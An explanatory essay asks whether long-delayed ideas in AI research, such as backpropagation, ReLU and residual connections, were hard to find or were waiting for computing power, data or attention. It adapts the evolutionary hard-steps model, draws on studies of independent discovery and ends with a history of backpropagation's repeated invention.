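# Long-delayed ideas in AI research: hard to find, or waiting for computers and data?

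## What are hard steps, and what would one look like in research?

Most current AI systems are neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting a large set of numbers. Much of their success depends on a few techniques that take only a line or two to write down. Backpropagation computes how each of these numbers affects the network's error. The ReLU function replaces negative values with zero. A residual connection adds the input of one stage of the network to that stage's output. Attention takes a weighted average over many items, such as the words of a sentence. These techniques came into general use between the 1980s and the late 2010s, but someone had stated several of them, or could have, decades earlier.

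The reasons for the long delays are disputed, and many accounts come from people with a stake in who was first. The ideas may have been hard to find, they may have been of little use before fast computers and large datasets existed, or researchers may have known of them and passed them over. People who study evolution have a similar debate about the long gaps in the history of life, and it has produced a precise model of what "hard to find" could mean.

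### Carter's argument and Hanson's locks

The physicist Brandon Carter proposed the hard-steps model in *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution* (1983). According to *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2025), he started from the coincidence that humans appeared roughly 5 billion years after the Earth formed, while the Sun will burn steadily for about 10 billion years in all. The two times agree within a factor of about two, although nothing obvious ties the pace of evolution to the life of a star.

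Carter then asked how long intelligent observers would take to evolve, on average, if a planet stayed habitable forever. If the average were far below 10 billion years, humans should have appeared when Earth was much younger. An average close to 10 billion would be another unexplained coincidence. If the average is far longer, most planets never produce observers, and the few that do usually produce them late in the time available before their star burns out. Carter preferred the last possibility and concluded in the paper's abstract that the chain leading to humans contained at least one highly improbable link, and probably no more than two.

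Such a link is a hard step, an advance expected to take much longer than the time available because each try is unlikely to succeed. In the model, the steps must happen in a fixed order, and each has a small, constant chance of happening per unit of time once the previous step is complete.

The standard illustration comes from the economist Robin Hanson's *The Great Filter* (1998). Imagine you have one hour to pick five locks by trial and error. The locks have one to five dials of ten numbers each, so the expected times to open them are 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. Nearly everyone will fail. Among the few who open all five, the first two locks take 0.0096 and 0.075 hours on average, close to their usual times. The third takes 0.20 hours. The fourth and fifth take 0.24 hours each, although the fifth is ten times harder, and the average time left at the end is also 0.24 hours.

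A short derivation shows why. Let step *i* have a chance *f*ᵢ of success per unit of time, so small that success is unlikely even over the whole window *T*. The probability density for the steps taking durations *t*₁, *t*₂ and so on up to *t*ₙ is then approximately *f*₁*f*₂…*f*ₙ, which does not depend on the durations. If all the steps finish within the window, every way of dividing it into *n* waits and one leftover piece is therefore equally likely. Each of the *n* + 1 pieces has an average length of *T*/(*n* + 1), so the *m*-th step comes on average at *mT*/(*n* + 1). Difficulty affects only the probability of finishing all the steps in time, which is about *f*₁*f*₂…*f*ₙ*T*ⁿ/*n*!. For the last two locks alone, that is 0.1 × 0.01 / 2, or one run in two thousand.

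These are averages, and individual cases vary widely. Hanson puts the standard deviation of each gap at at least 76 percent of its mean, so a few dates from one history cannot strongly confirm or refute the model.

A long delay before an idea was found is weak evidence of how hard that idea was to find. A list of famous inventions includes only inventions that somebody made, just as Hanson's averages include only the runs that ended in success. If an idea with an expected wait of five hundred years were found in the first seventy years of a field, its delay would look much like that of an idea with an expected wait of a hundred years.

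### Waiting for oxygen

Some waits involve no luck. In a later blog post, *Life Without Hard Steps?*, Hanson distinguished repeated tries at a rare solution from delays, in which a process has to run for a roughly fixed time, and from enabling steps, in which some condition has to change first. A further type allows only one try, with permanent failure if it goes wrong. Doubling the number of people trying combinations halves the expected time to open a lock, but it doesn't open a bank vault on a timer any sooner. Repeated tries and delays can still be hard to tell apart from outside, because a hundred easy steps averaging a year each will take a century, give or take about ten years, which looks much like a fixed delay.

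Carter had found it hard to think of any reason why humans should have been "greatly delayed" if evolution was quick. Mills and colleagues reply that earth scientists can think of several. They propose that there may have been no hard steps, and that each major advance came when the environment first permitted it. Their main example is oxygen. The air held almost none until 2.4 to 2.2 billion years ago, when up to 52 percent of Earth's history had passed. Oxygen settled near its modern level only 420 to 400 million years ago, when about 91 percent of that history had passed. Judging by the highest permanent settlements, people need 53 to 59 percent of today's oxygen, and an open fire needs nearly 88 percent. On those figures, neither humans nor fuel-burning industry could have lasted during the first nine-tenths of Earth's history, even if evolution had been quick.

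Oxygen levels match the timing of animals less closely. Animals need perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent of the present oxygen level, and by some estimates the air passed that threshold hundreds of millions of years before the first animal fossils. If those estimates are right, oxygen was necessary, but something else determined when animals appeared. Mills and colleagues say that a change in the environment removes an obstacle, which helps explain when an innovation came but not the innovation itself.

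If Mills and colleagues are right, we would expect several lineages to make the same advance at about the same time once an obstacle lifts. But the usual candidates for hard steps, such as photosynthesis that releases oxygen, seem to have happened only once. Mills and colleagues answer that other origins may have died out without trace, or that the first lineage to succeed may have crowded out the others. They point to *Paulinella*, an amoeba whose ancestors acquired their own photosynthetic bodies 90 to 140 million years ago, long after the ancestors of plants did. Biologists know of only three such species. If the group had lived and died out a billion years earlier, nobody could recognise it as a second origin. The counterpart in research is independent rediscovery, when people find the same idea without knowing of each other's work. The next section uses it as a test.

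Hanson grants that any single step might have waited for the environment, since too little is known to rule it out. His objection in *Life Without Hard Steps?* is that the major changes are spread fairly evenly through Earth's history, and the typical gap between them is similar to the billion years or so for which the planet will remain habitable. The hard-steps model predicts both patterns, and without it Hanson sees only a remarkable coincidence. Mills and colleagues accept that the spacing fits the model, with their five candidate steps averaging 0.84 billion years apart, and they do not claim to have falsified it. The model lets gaps vary so widely that five events are weak evidence for either side.

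Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, combines the two accounts by adding "forbidden" periods to the model, stretches after a hard step during which the next one cannot happen. For instance, photosynthesis began releasing oxygen perhaps half a billion years before the gas built up in the air. If the forbidden periods add up to Δ, the last of *n* steps comes on average at (*nT* + Δ)/(*n* + 1). Tracing more of the waiting to the environment therefore reduces the number of hard steps that the same dates support. Humans arrived about 80 percent of the way through Earth's habitable time, which fits four hard steps if there were no delays. With 1.5 billion years of forced waiting, the best fit falls to between two and three.

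Computing power may have played the part of oxygen in AI. An idea that works only in a network too large for any existing machine can't succeed until a more powerful machine is built. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) estimated that the power of ordinary computers had recently been growing tenfold about every 6.7 years. At that rate, an idea that needed a thousand times more power than its inventor had would be delayed by about twenty years, however many people had thought of it.

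### Hard for evolution, hard for engineers

Shulman and Bostrom used the hard-steps model for a different purpose. Several writers had argued that engineers should be able to produce human intelligence because blind evolution did. That argument infers first that intelligence was not hard to evolve, because it did evolve, and then that what is not hard for evolution is not extremely difficult for engineers. Much of the paper deals with the first inference. Intelligent observers will always find that intelligence evolved on their own planet, even if it evolved on almost no others, so the fact that it evolved here shows little about how hard it was to evolve. Shulman and Bostrom don't defend the second inference. They say it rests on optimism about researchers' ability to find clever new methods, which needs evidence from elsewhere.

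In slides for a talk, *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman asks, "Hard for evolution, hard for us?" Fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission are hard for evolution but relatively easy for a modern civilisation. Evolution makes random changes in huge populations over many generations, while people have less time and fewer resources but can use theory and foresight. If foresight speeds up the search, a problem that evolution solved should be no harder for engineers than it was for evolution.

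Delayed ideas in AI raise the question of whether engineers face hard steps of their own. Hanson's lock-picking example helps show what that would require. His lock-picker has no memory. An engineer would cross off the combinations that had failed, but this only halves the expected number of tries. A five-dial lock has 100,000 combinations, but if it clicked whenever a single dial was right, nobody would need more than fifty tries. Hanson describes hard steps as a search over a mostly flat landscape, where a near miss looks no better than a wild guess. An idea could be hard for clever people to find for the same reason, if half of it brought no visible improvement, or if it worked only with another change that nobody had yet made.

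Shulman and Bostrom mention that evolution could also get stuck if an early type of nervous system spread everywhere and left no room for a better one. They think similar dead ends could conceivably trap human engineers, though engineers are better at changing course.

To apply the model to research, it makes sense to count time in years of work rather than calendar years, because the chance of success per calendar year changes as the number of researchers grows. If each year of work has the same small chance of success, the steps spread out evenly over the total effort, so in a growing field they become more frequent in recent years. The number of people looking would then be enough to explain a cluster of discoveries in the 2010s.

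A design-hard step here means an advance that people deliberately searching for it are unlikely to find in a given year, even though everything needed to use it is available. Without that last condition, any idea that had to wait for a faster computer would count.

### Three explanations and four dates

Hard search means that an idea came late because it was hard to think of or to pick out. Picking it out matters as much as thinking of it, because a good proposal may sit among hundreds of bad ones that look equally promising. Missing resources means that researchers lacked the computing power, data or tools. Neglect means that the idea was known and usable, but people did not believe it, read about it or try it. These explanations can overlap. For example, slow computers may have made an idea look worse than it was and so led people to neglect it.

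Separating these explanations requires four dates for each idea: when it first became possible, when someone first stated it, when someone first showed it to work on a task people cared about, and when it came into general use. For example, an imaginary technique might have been possible to write down and use in 1960, appeared in print in 1970, won on a real task in 1990 and been adopted by most practitioners by 2000. Difficulty finding the idea could explain the first ten years. Over the next twenty, hard search can only mean that the idea was hard to pick out, and missing resources or neglect become more likely explanations. The first date is the least certain, because it depends on a judgement about what the idea needed. Disputes over credit concern the second date.

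### A network with nine numbers

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers in it. A very small one can take two inputs, each 0 or 1, and output 1 only when exactly one of them is 1. It has two intermediate units, called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the inputs by its own weights, adds the products and a constant, and passes the sum through an activation function, here ReLU. The first neuron computes max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂) and the second max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1). The output is the first neuron's value minus twice the second's.

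| Inputs | First neuron | Second neuron | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The two neurons form one layer and the output forms another. Larger networks stack many layers, each using the results of the one before. This network has nine adjustable numbers: six weights and three constants (two of them zero).

Without the activation function, the two layers would reduce to a single formula, *ax*₁ + *bx*₂ + *c*. For any such formula, the outputs for (0, 0) and (1, 1) have the same sum as the outputs for (1, 0) and (0, 1). The task requires these sums to be 0 and 2, so no choice of weights could work.

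In practice, a network learns its weights instead of having them set by hand. It starts with random weights and adjusts them using training data, a collection of inputs with the right answers, which here would be the four rows of the table. The usual method, gradient descent, measures the error, works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower it, and moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. Suppose all the numbers are right except the output's weight on the second neuron, which is −1 instead of −2. For the inputs (1, 1), the network gives 1 when the answer is 0, so the squared error is 1. At this point, the squared error rises at a rate of 2 per unit increase in the weight, so gradient descent lowers the weight. With a step size of 0.1, the weight moves to −1.2 and the squared error falls to 0.64. After ten such steps, with the other numbers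 held fixed, the weight is about −1.89.

One could find these slopes by nudging each weight in turn and rerunning the network, which takes one extra run per weight. Backpropagation computes them all in a single backward pass.

Gradient descent works because it is possible to compute which way to change each weight to reduce the error. Researchers have no such gradient to follow for larger choices, such as which activation function to use, how to connect the layers, or how to compute the gradients in the first place. They settle these questions by thought and trial, and the delayed ideas are all answers to questions of this kind.

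Each trial requires arithmetic. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations available or used, counted in FLOP, short for floating-point operations. Running the small network once takes 12 FLOP, not counting ReLU, because each of its six weights requires one multiplication and one addition. Two operations per weight is a good rule of thumb for many large networks too, and a training step with backpropagation takes about three times as many operations as just running the network. Training a network with a million weights on a million examples, going through them ten times, therefore takes about 60 trillion FLOP. At a million operations a second, that would take almost two years. The fastest supercomputer of 2012, which Shulman and Bostrom put at 10¹⁶ operations a second, could in principle do it in 0.006 seconds.

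## How can a hard search be told apart from a shortage of computing power or data?

The date of a discovery is not enough to tell whether the idea was hard to find or had to wait for computing power or data. Suppose 200 researchers work in a field, and each has a 1 in 8,000 chance per year of finding a certain idea. The field then has about a 1 in 40 chance per year, so the average wait is 40 years. Now suppose instead that nobody could get the idea to work on any computer built in the first 38 years, and that afterwards each researcher has a 1 in 400 chance per year of finding it. The average wait is again 40 years, but 38 of them are due to the lack of an adequate computer.

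The discovery rate *r* is *E* × *p*, where *E* is the number of years of work people put in per calendar year and *p* is the chance of success per year of work. If an idea is hard to find, *p* is low throughout. If it is waiting for computing power or data, *p* is close to zero until these reach some threshold and high after that. Neglect mostly affects what happens after somebody has found the idea, so it doesn't change *p*.

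The effort put into a search is hard to measure. The sociologist Robert Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, pointed out that we usually know who solved a problem but not how many others worked on it without success. Without that number, a low rate of discovery can be mistaken for a sign of a difficult idea when few people were looking. Twenty people who each had a 1 in 800 chance of success a year would also wait 40 years on average, although the idea would be ten times easier to find than in the first example.

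### What a second discovery adds

The two imaginary fields differ in what happens after the first discovery. If news of it has not spread, the chance that somebody else makes the same discovery within the next *t* years is 1 − e^(−*rt*), where *r* is the average number of discoveries per year. For the idea that is hard throughout, *r* is 1/40, and the chance of a second discovery within one year is about 2.5 percent. For the idea that had been waiting for a machine, *r* is now 1/2, and the chance is 39 percent, about 16 times as high. Two or more further discoveries within the year are about 300 times as likely for the idea that had been waiting (9 percent against 0.03 percent). Clusters of discoveries therefore count against hard search.

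These ratios hold only if we picked the idea without knowing it had a twin. Among a hundred ideas with an average wait of 40 years, two or three will have a twin within a year by chance, and those may well be the ones people remember. The ratios also assume that effort stays constant. If the field grows from 200 people to 2,000, the hard idea's rate rises to one in four per year and the chance of a twin within a year rises to 22 percent, even though the idea is no easier to find.

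### Five tests

Five kinds of evidence bear on this question, including independent rediscovery. The table shows what we would expect to see if a single explanation accounted for the whole delay.

| Test | Hard search | Missing resources | Neglect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent rediscovery | Rare and scattered | Frequent once the resource arrives | Frequent, because earlier work goes unread |
| Longest gap | Before the first statement | Before the idea first works on a real task | Between a usable idea and general use |
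| Benefit on the machines of the day | Yes | None, or too small to notice | Yes |
| Clusters in time | Only where effort grows | Soon after the resource arrives | After a change of opinion or publicity |
| Automated search | Needs very many trials | Needs few trials, but on large machines | Needs few trials, on modest machines |

The easiest thing to check is where the longest gap in an idea's history falls. When Bell Labs went to patent the transistor in 1948, it turned out that the physicist Julius Lilienfeld had filed a patent for a similar device in 1926. Potter (2025), in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, writes that the materials of the 1920s almost certainly made a working version impossible. Lilienfeld already had the idea, so the difficulty of thinking of it can't explain those 22 years. In other cases, a gap of this kind may mean that the idea was hard to pick out.

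The missing resource may be another idea. Michael O'Nan and Leonard Scott independently proved a theorem about groups of permutations in 1979, and most of it turned out to be in an 1870 book by Camille Jordan. Whitty (2014), in *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics*, quotes a colleague's explanation that the theorem had little use until mathematicians had a classification of the basic building blocks of finite groups. If that is right, Jordan's result had little use for more than a century because another result was missing. If an AI technique was delayed because it needed another idea, a faster computer would not have helped, and we would have to ask whether that idea was hard to find.

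To test whether an idea would have helped on the computers of its day, one can train a network with and without it, using no more computation and data than a researcher had at the time. If the idea helps, a shortage of computing power can't explain why nobody used it, though it might still explain why nobody found it, because the failed trials along the way also took computing time. Today's experimenters also know good settings for the rest of the network, so their results probably overstate how much the idea would have helped then.

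Clusters of independent discoveries are harder to interpret. A newly available resource could cause one. Lemley (2011), in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, describes how several inventors would make portable versions of devices that had needed a power outlet if batteries suddenly became much cheaper and longer-lasting. Demand can also cause a cluster, as when many people suddenly want online social networks and many others try to build them. What Whitty calls an "unlocking idea" can do the same. Around 2003, at least three independent proofs of one theorem in algebra appeared, all relying on a 70-page classification from 1987. When computing power, data, known methods and the number of researchers all grow together, the timing of a cluster alone cannot show which of them mattered.

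An automated search is a program that generates candidate techniques, such as new activation functions, and tests each one. If it finds the technique within a few hundred trials, good answers are fairly common among the alternatives, but if it needs a hundred thousand, they are rare, as in Hanson's five-dial lock. The number of trials is a separate measure from the amount of computing they require, because a program that finishes in an afternoon today may do more arithmetic than a 1980s laboratory could do in years. People also choose the pieces that the program combines, and if they do so after the discovery, their choice may already contain much of the answer.

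### Counting simultaneous discoveries

Sociologists were collecting cases of independent discovery long before anyone applied the idea to AI. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 in *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922). Merton's 1961 collection had 264 cases according to *Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025), or 261 according to Potter. The psychologist Dean Simonton later assembled 1,434. Merton concluded that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators turn to the problem, which in the formula means that *p* and *E* are both high. Lemley makes the stronger claim that almost all significant new technologies were invented by two or more independent teams at nearly the same time.

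A list of independent discoveries cannot support a claim about "almost all" discoveries, because it leaves out those that only one person made. Clancy makes this objection in *How common is independent discovery?* and looks for studies that cover all the work in a field. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2 percent said that somebody had already beaten them to the result of their current project. If they were halfway through on average, the risk of being beaten over a whole project was about 2.5 percent. Structural biologists deposit nearly every protein model in a shared database before publication, and 2.9 percent of the proteins there had been worked out independently by more than one team. Clancy roughly estimates that if a scientist drops a project that would have taken a year, there is a 54 to 67 percent chance that nobody else will publish the result in the next 20 years.

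A rate of 2.5 percent a year means an average wait of 40 years. So an ordinary paper has about the same discovery rate as the hard idea in the example above, probably because hardly anyone else was looking for the same result. Important problems attract far more people. The most popular group of related proteins received almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical group. If an important idea has a 10 percent chance of being found each year, the chance that it stays unfound for 20 years falls to 12 percent.

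Potter's own count fits this pattern. Of about 190 major inventions made between 1800 and 1970, 105 (55 percent) had more than one plausibly independent description or serious attempt, and 72 (38 percent) had more than one success or near-success. Both shares are far above Clancy's figures but well short of "almost all".

Clancy expects the exceptions to be ideas whose importance nobody could see in advance, because few people would be working on them. Potter doubts that such ideas are at much risk, since the 190 inventions include some whose value became clear only later. Potter considers this weak evidence, however, because nobody has counted those inventions separately. Several of the delayed AI techniques could be ideas of this kind. For example, nobody could tell from the formula max(0, *x*) alone how much would come to depend on it.

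The typical rate is a poor guide to any particular idea. Suppose every discovery had the same expected number of independent makers, say one. Fewer than 1 in 170 of the discoveries that anyone made would then have five or more makers. Li and colleagues examined four collections, including Merton's and Simonton's, and found far more discoveries with many makers than a single rate would produce. Either some discoveries are much easier to make than others, or the supposedly independent discoveries influence one another. They favour the second explanation but still think the data support Merton's view that breakthroughs are inevitable.

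A lack of rediscoveries is weaker evidence than a cluster of them. Once a result is published, the people best able to find it again usually read about it and stop looking. Merton inferred that discoveries made only once would have been made by others if the first success had not cut their work short. The historian John Hedley Brooke calls these cases "forestalled multiples". Merton's inference may often be true, but it also means that no list of single discoveries could count against the theory, and Merton described the hypothesis as "apparently incorrigible".

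When a publication goes unread, the search continues as if nobody had succeeded, so the time until the next discovery gives a second sample of the wait. *Re-inventing Willis* traces the branching process, a mathematical model in which each individual leaves a random number of descendants. Mathematicians described it in the 1840s, and others found it again in the 1870s, in 1922, around 1930 and several times between 1938 and 1947. The basic model can be worked out with pen and paper, so a lack of machines doesn't explain the gaps. They lasted decades at first and then shortened, as we would expect if more people were working on related problems. An AI technique first published in an obscure place gives us the same kind of evidence when someone rediscovers it.

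Barriers between countries have a similar effect. During the Cold War, Clancy reports, mathematicians on one side often went decades without finding what the other side knew. The American mathematician Persi Diaconis was stuck on one problem for 20 years before he learned that Soviet scientists had worked extensively on such questions. Both sides had enough knowledge and talent, yet they did not always find the same things.

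### When are two discoveries the same?

All these counts depend on deciding which discoveries are the same, and people often decide this afterwards, when a finished theory shows what the earlier pieces have in common. Thomas Kuhn made this objection in 1959 about the conservation of energy, a standard example of simultaneous discovery with 12 pioneers. In a passage that Whitty quotes, Kuhn says that the "experimental and conceptual elements" of the theory emerged first, and that others soon put them together. A 2026 conference paper, *Kuhn Revisited*, calls Kuhn's essay "as flawed as it was insightful" and extends the list to 20 people. But it says they grasped essential parts of the concept, so Kuhn's objection still applies.

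Looser definitions of "the same discovery" produce more matches. Li and colleagues treat two papers as versions of one discovery if both displace the same earlier paper, meaning that later researchers cite them and stop citing the older work. By this measure, Alonzo Church's work of 1936 and Alan Turing's of 1937 count as one discovery because both displaced a paper by Kurt Gödel, even though Church used a calculus of functions and Turing an imaginary machine. Any two methods that made deep networks trainable would also count as one discovery. This measure may be a good way to study whether progress on a problem was inevitable, but it can't show how hard a particular technique was to find.

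*Re-inventing Willis* applies a stricter rule, that a rediscovery must reach the same result by the same mathematical route, and still finds repeats for nearly everything it covers. Some cases will still be borderline. Michaël Bikard, who looks for pairs of papers that later authors habitually cite together, remarks in INSEAD Knowledge that some of these twins are more identical than others. But the AI techniques are short enough to make a strict rule practical. For example, a residual connection adds a layer's input unchanged to its output, so a network that adds an altered version of the input has a related technique, which should be counted separately.

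### What a long wait can show

The time each step toward intelligence took to evolve is weak evidence of how difficult that step was, because observers exist only where every necessary step succeeded in time. Shulman contrasts intelligence with sonar, which bats and dolphins use but observers don't need in order to exist. If sonar were extremely hard to evolve, people would probably live on a planet without it, so finding it on Earth is evidence that it isn't. AI techniques are like sonar in this respect, because people would exist even if no one had ever thought of residual connections, which make very deep networks easier to train.

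Part of the selection effect remains, since nobody can list the techniques that haven't been found yet. Suppose a field is 70 years old and research effort has been constant. Among ideas found by now, one with an average wait of 100 years is about seven times as likely to have appeared in the fortieth year as one with an average wait of 10 years. If an idea was usable all along, a late date is therefore fair evidence that it was not easy to find, but the date can't show whether its average wait was 100 years or 500.

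A list of open problems drawn up at the start would do better, because it would still include the unsolved ones. By year 70, researchers would have found about half of the 100-year ideas and 13 percent of the 500-year ideas. A similar record exists for AI, since people wrote down what they were trying to do and sometimes recorded that it had failed. Carter had no such record for planets where evolution stalled.

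### Hindsight and vague precursors

Knowing the answer makes an old text look more complete than it was. Lemley cites the economist George Stigler's argument that someone had at least suggested each major idea in economics before its recognised author did. If other fields are similar, a determined reader can find a precursor for almost any idea.

The explanation for a delay can depend on what we count as the first statement of an idea. Imagine a technique that one person hinted at in 1950, another described in full in 1980, and many people were using by 1990. If the hint counts, the idea lay unused for 40 years, and we should suspect neglect or missing resources. If it doesn't, nobody stated the idea for the first 30 of those years, and a hard search becomes a plausible explanation. Counting hints as statements therefore weakens the case for a hard search in two ways, because it makes the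 first statement earlier and increases the number of rediscoveries.

Potter's rule is a reasonable compromise. An earlier description counts if it includes a basic mechanism that could plausibly have worked. Lilienfeld's patent meets this standard, but a remark that a solid-state amplifier would be nice to have doesn't. For a neural network, a comparable rule would be that a competent reader at the time could have built the network from the text. A paper that contains the function max(0, *x*) has not proposed ReLU unless it applies the function to a neuron's input.

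Hindsight also affects our estimate of when an idea first became possible. Once we know which version succeeded, we tend to list only what that version needs and forget the alternatives that looked equally promising. Even if the finished technique needs only one line of code and an ordinary computer, the person looking for it needed a reason to try that line before hundreds of others.

Claims that a discovery was independent often rest on the word of the people involved, which is not always reliable. Merton and Elinor Barber found more than 150 occasions on which Freud showed an interest in priority, although Ernest Jones wrote in a biography that Freud "was never interested in questions of priority". People can also be honestly mistaken, as Freud himself observed, because they may have long forgotten the source of an idea that seems original. The safest cases are those in which contact was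 unlikely. For example, the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence used in adding up powers of whole numbers, appeared in posthumous works by Takakazu Seki in Japan in 1712 and Jacob Bernoulli in Switzerland in 1713.

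## Why did neural networks go without backpropagation until the 1980s?

Between 1960 and 1986, people in six fields invented backpropagation, in most cases apparently without knowing of each other's work. Researchers trying to train neural networks with more than one adjustable layer had the most obvious use for it, but nearly all of them did without it until the 1980s. Some had looked for such a method for years without finding one, while others heard about backpropagation and rejected it.

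### One backward pass

The small network from the first section, with two hidden neurons between its inputs and its output, can show how the method works. Suppose again that the output's weight on the second hidden neuron is −1 instead of −2. For the inputs (1, 1), the hidden neurons have the values 2 and 1, and the network outputs 1 instead of 0, so the squared error is 1.

Backpropagation starts from the error and works back toward the inputs. The squared error *y*² rises at a rate of 2*y* as the output *y* increases. Here that rate is 2, and it is the output's error signal. The slope for each of the output's weights is this signal times the value that came in through that weight. Each hidden neuron's signal is the output's signal times the weight connecting the two, times the slope of the hidden neuron's activation function. For ReLU, that slope is 1 whenever the neuron's sum is positive,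 as both sums are here, so the signals are 2 × 1 = 2 for the first neuron and 2 × (−1) = −2 for the second.

| Adjustable number | Signal × incoming value | Slope of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Output's weight on the first neuron | 2 × 2 | 4 |
| Output's weight on the second neuron | 2 × 1 | 2 |
| Output's constant | 2 × 1 | 2 |
| First neuron's two weights and constant | 2 × 1 | 2 each |
| Second neuron's two weights and constant | −2 × 1 | −2 each |

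Raising one of the first neuron's weights from 1 to 1.01 confirms the result. The output becomes 1.01 and the squared error becomes 1.0201, so the error rises by about twice as much as the weight.

Most early neural networks used a threshold rather than ReLU, so a neuron output 1 if its sum exceeded some level and 0 otherwise. A tiny change in a weight almost never changes such a neuron's output, because the slope is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where the output jumps. Multiplying the hidden neurons' signals by zero makes every slope in the first layer zero, so gradient descent cannot adjust that layer's weights.

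Estimating the gradient for a network with a million weights by nudging each weight in turn takes a million and one runs of the network, including one baseline run, while backpropagation takes about as much computation as three runs. In 1982, the optimisation specialist Philip Wolfe complained of a "common misconception" that computing the gradient of a function of *n* variables takes about *n* + 1 times as much work as computing the function, and put the usual ratio at 1.5. Griewank (2012), in *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?*, quotes Wolfe and gives a ratio of exactly three for calculations built from basic arithmetic, counting only the multiplications.

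Backpropagation saves computation by sharing work between paths. A weight near the input affects the output along many paths, and its slope is a sum over all of them. If five more layers of 100 neurons each lie between that weight's neuron and a single output, there are ten billion paths. The backward pass doesn't need to follow each one, because each neuron's signal already contains the total for every path from that neuron to the output. One multiplication for each of about 50,000 connections is enough. Backpropagation is therefore an efficient way of applying the chain rule, the rule for the slopes of nested functions that Leibniz wrote down in 1676, to large networks. For this reason Schmidhuber (2022), in *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning*, rejects the claim that it is just the chain rule. But the computer must store the intermediate values from the forward run, and Griewank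 notes that memory was a serious worry on early machines.

### Nine inventions

Control engineers were the first to develop methods like backpropagation. To plan a rocket's flight, they divided the flight into stages, with the position and speed at each stage depending on the previous stage and on the controls. They then worked backward from the end to compute how a small change to the controls at each stage would affect the end of the flight. The stages correspond to the layers of a network and the controls to its weights. Henry Kelley published such a method in 1960 and Arthur Bryson in 1961, and Stuart Dreyfus derived it from the chain rule alone in 1962. Schmidhuber calls these methods precursors because they passed full tables of derivatives from each stage to the one before, did not allow for links that skip a stage, and did not save computation where most links are absent. Schmidhuber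 is an interested party, as he acknowledges, and his history gives a prominent place to work from his own laboratory.

According to Griewank, Seppo Linnainmaa, a student in Helsinki, had the idea behind backpropagation in 1970. He wanted to know how much each rounding error in a long calculation affects the final result. Mathematically, this is the same as finding how much each neuron affects a network's error.

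| When | Who | What for | First publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960–62 | Kelley, Bryson, Dreyfus | Control of flight paths and other staged processes | 1960 |
| About 1965 | Ostrovskii | Models of chemical processes | 1971 |
| 1970 | Linnainmaa | Rounding errors | 1970, in Finnish |
| About 1971 | Werbos | Neural networks | 1974, in a thesis |
| 1980 | Speelpenning | Programs that write code for derivatives | 1980 |
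| 1982 | Parker | Neural networks | 1985 |
| 1982 | Rumelhart | Neural networks | 1986 |
| 1983 | Baur and Strassen | Theory of the cost of arithmetic | 1983 |
| 1985 | Le Cun | Neural networks | 1985 |

Backpropagation was invented nine times in 27 years, an average of once every three years. At that rate, the chance of a second discovery within a year of any given one is 28 percent, while Clancy's surveys suggest about 2.5 percent for ordinary research. So backpropagation was not especially hard for science as a whole to find.

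The count depends on a few judgements. It treats the control engineers as one group and includes Yann Le Cun, whose method Rumelhart's group described as only "roughly" similar to theirs. It leaves out a team of circuit designers in the 1960s who started from the control engineers' equations, and Griewank, who rediscovered the method in 1987 after a colleague challenged him to name a function whose gradient would take much more computation than the function itself. A looser definition gives a much higher count. Schmidhuber (2014), in *Who invented backpropagation?*, lists nine works from the 1960s alone that discuss gradient descent in systems with many stages.

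Neural-network researchers found the method at a much lower rate. From the first perceptron in 1958 until 1981, only Paul Werbos clearly found it. Shun-ichi Amari may have been the second. In 1967 he proposed training all the layers of a network together by gradient descent, and he and a student tried it on a five-layer network with two adjustable layers. Schmidhuber credits Amari with the first network of this kind but considers the procedure generally less efficient than backpropagation. David Rumelhart, a psychologist in San Diego, accepted in a 1995 interview that Amari had made the discovery but said he "didn't do anything with it".

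Backpropagation was invented three more times between 1982 and 1985. Even counting Amari among the earlier inventors, the chance of three or more inventions in four years at the earlier rate would have been about 1 in 200. That figure overstates the surprise, because nobody would have calculated it without first noticing the cluster. Still, either more people were looking in the 1980s or something had made the method easier to find.

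### Searching with the wrong neurons

Early neural-network researchers used Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts's 1943 model of the neuron, which either fires or doesn't. Frank Rosenblatt used these neurons to build the perceptron, the best-known network of the 1950s. He usually wired the first layer at random and trained only the second. In a 1962 book he also tried to train both layers, with what he called a "back-propagating error-correction procedure". The experimenter knows the right answers only for the output neurons, so Rosenblatt used rules of thumb to invent error signals for the hidden ones. He found that learning became unstable unless the first layer changed much more slowly than the second.

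The same book discusses neurons with continuous outputs, which could have carried a gradient, but Rosenblatt doesn't seem to have combined them with his method of passing errors backward.

Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff at Stanford came close to backpropagation from another direction. Their Adaline of 1960 was a single threshold neuron that learned by gradient descent. They got round the threshold by measuring the error as the difference between the right answer and the weighted sum that went into the threshold. In the first version, the operator set a pattern with 16 switches, read the error off a voltmeter and turned knobs to reduce it. This method works for an output neuron but not for a hidden one, which has no right answer to compare with. Their larger machine, Madaline, therefore had an adjustable first layer and a fixed second layer that took a majority vote. If the majority was wrong,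 the machine adjusted the neurons that were closest to changing their votes.

Widrow and Lehr (1990) report in *30 Years of Adaptive Neural Networks* that the Stanford group tried to find a rule for training several adjustable layers, failed, and moved to signal processing, where a single Adaline was already useful for tasks such as cancelling echoes on telephone lines. Widrow later told interviewers that they would have given their "eye teeth" for something like backpropagation. He explained that it would not have worked with their neurons because it needs a smooth activation function, which nobody knew at the time.

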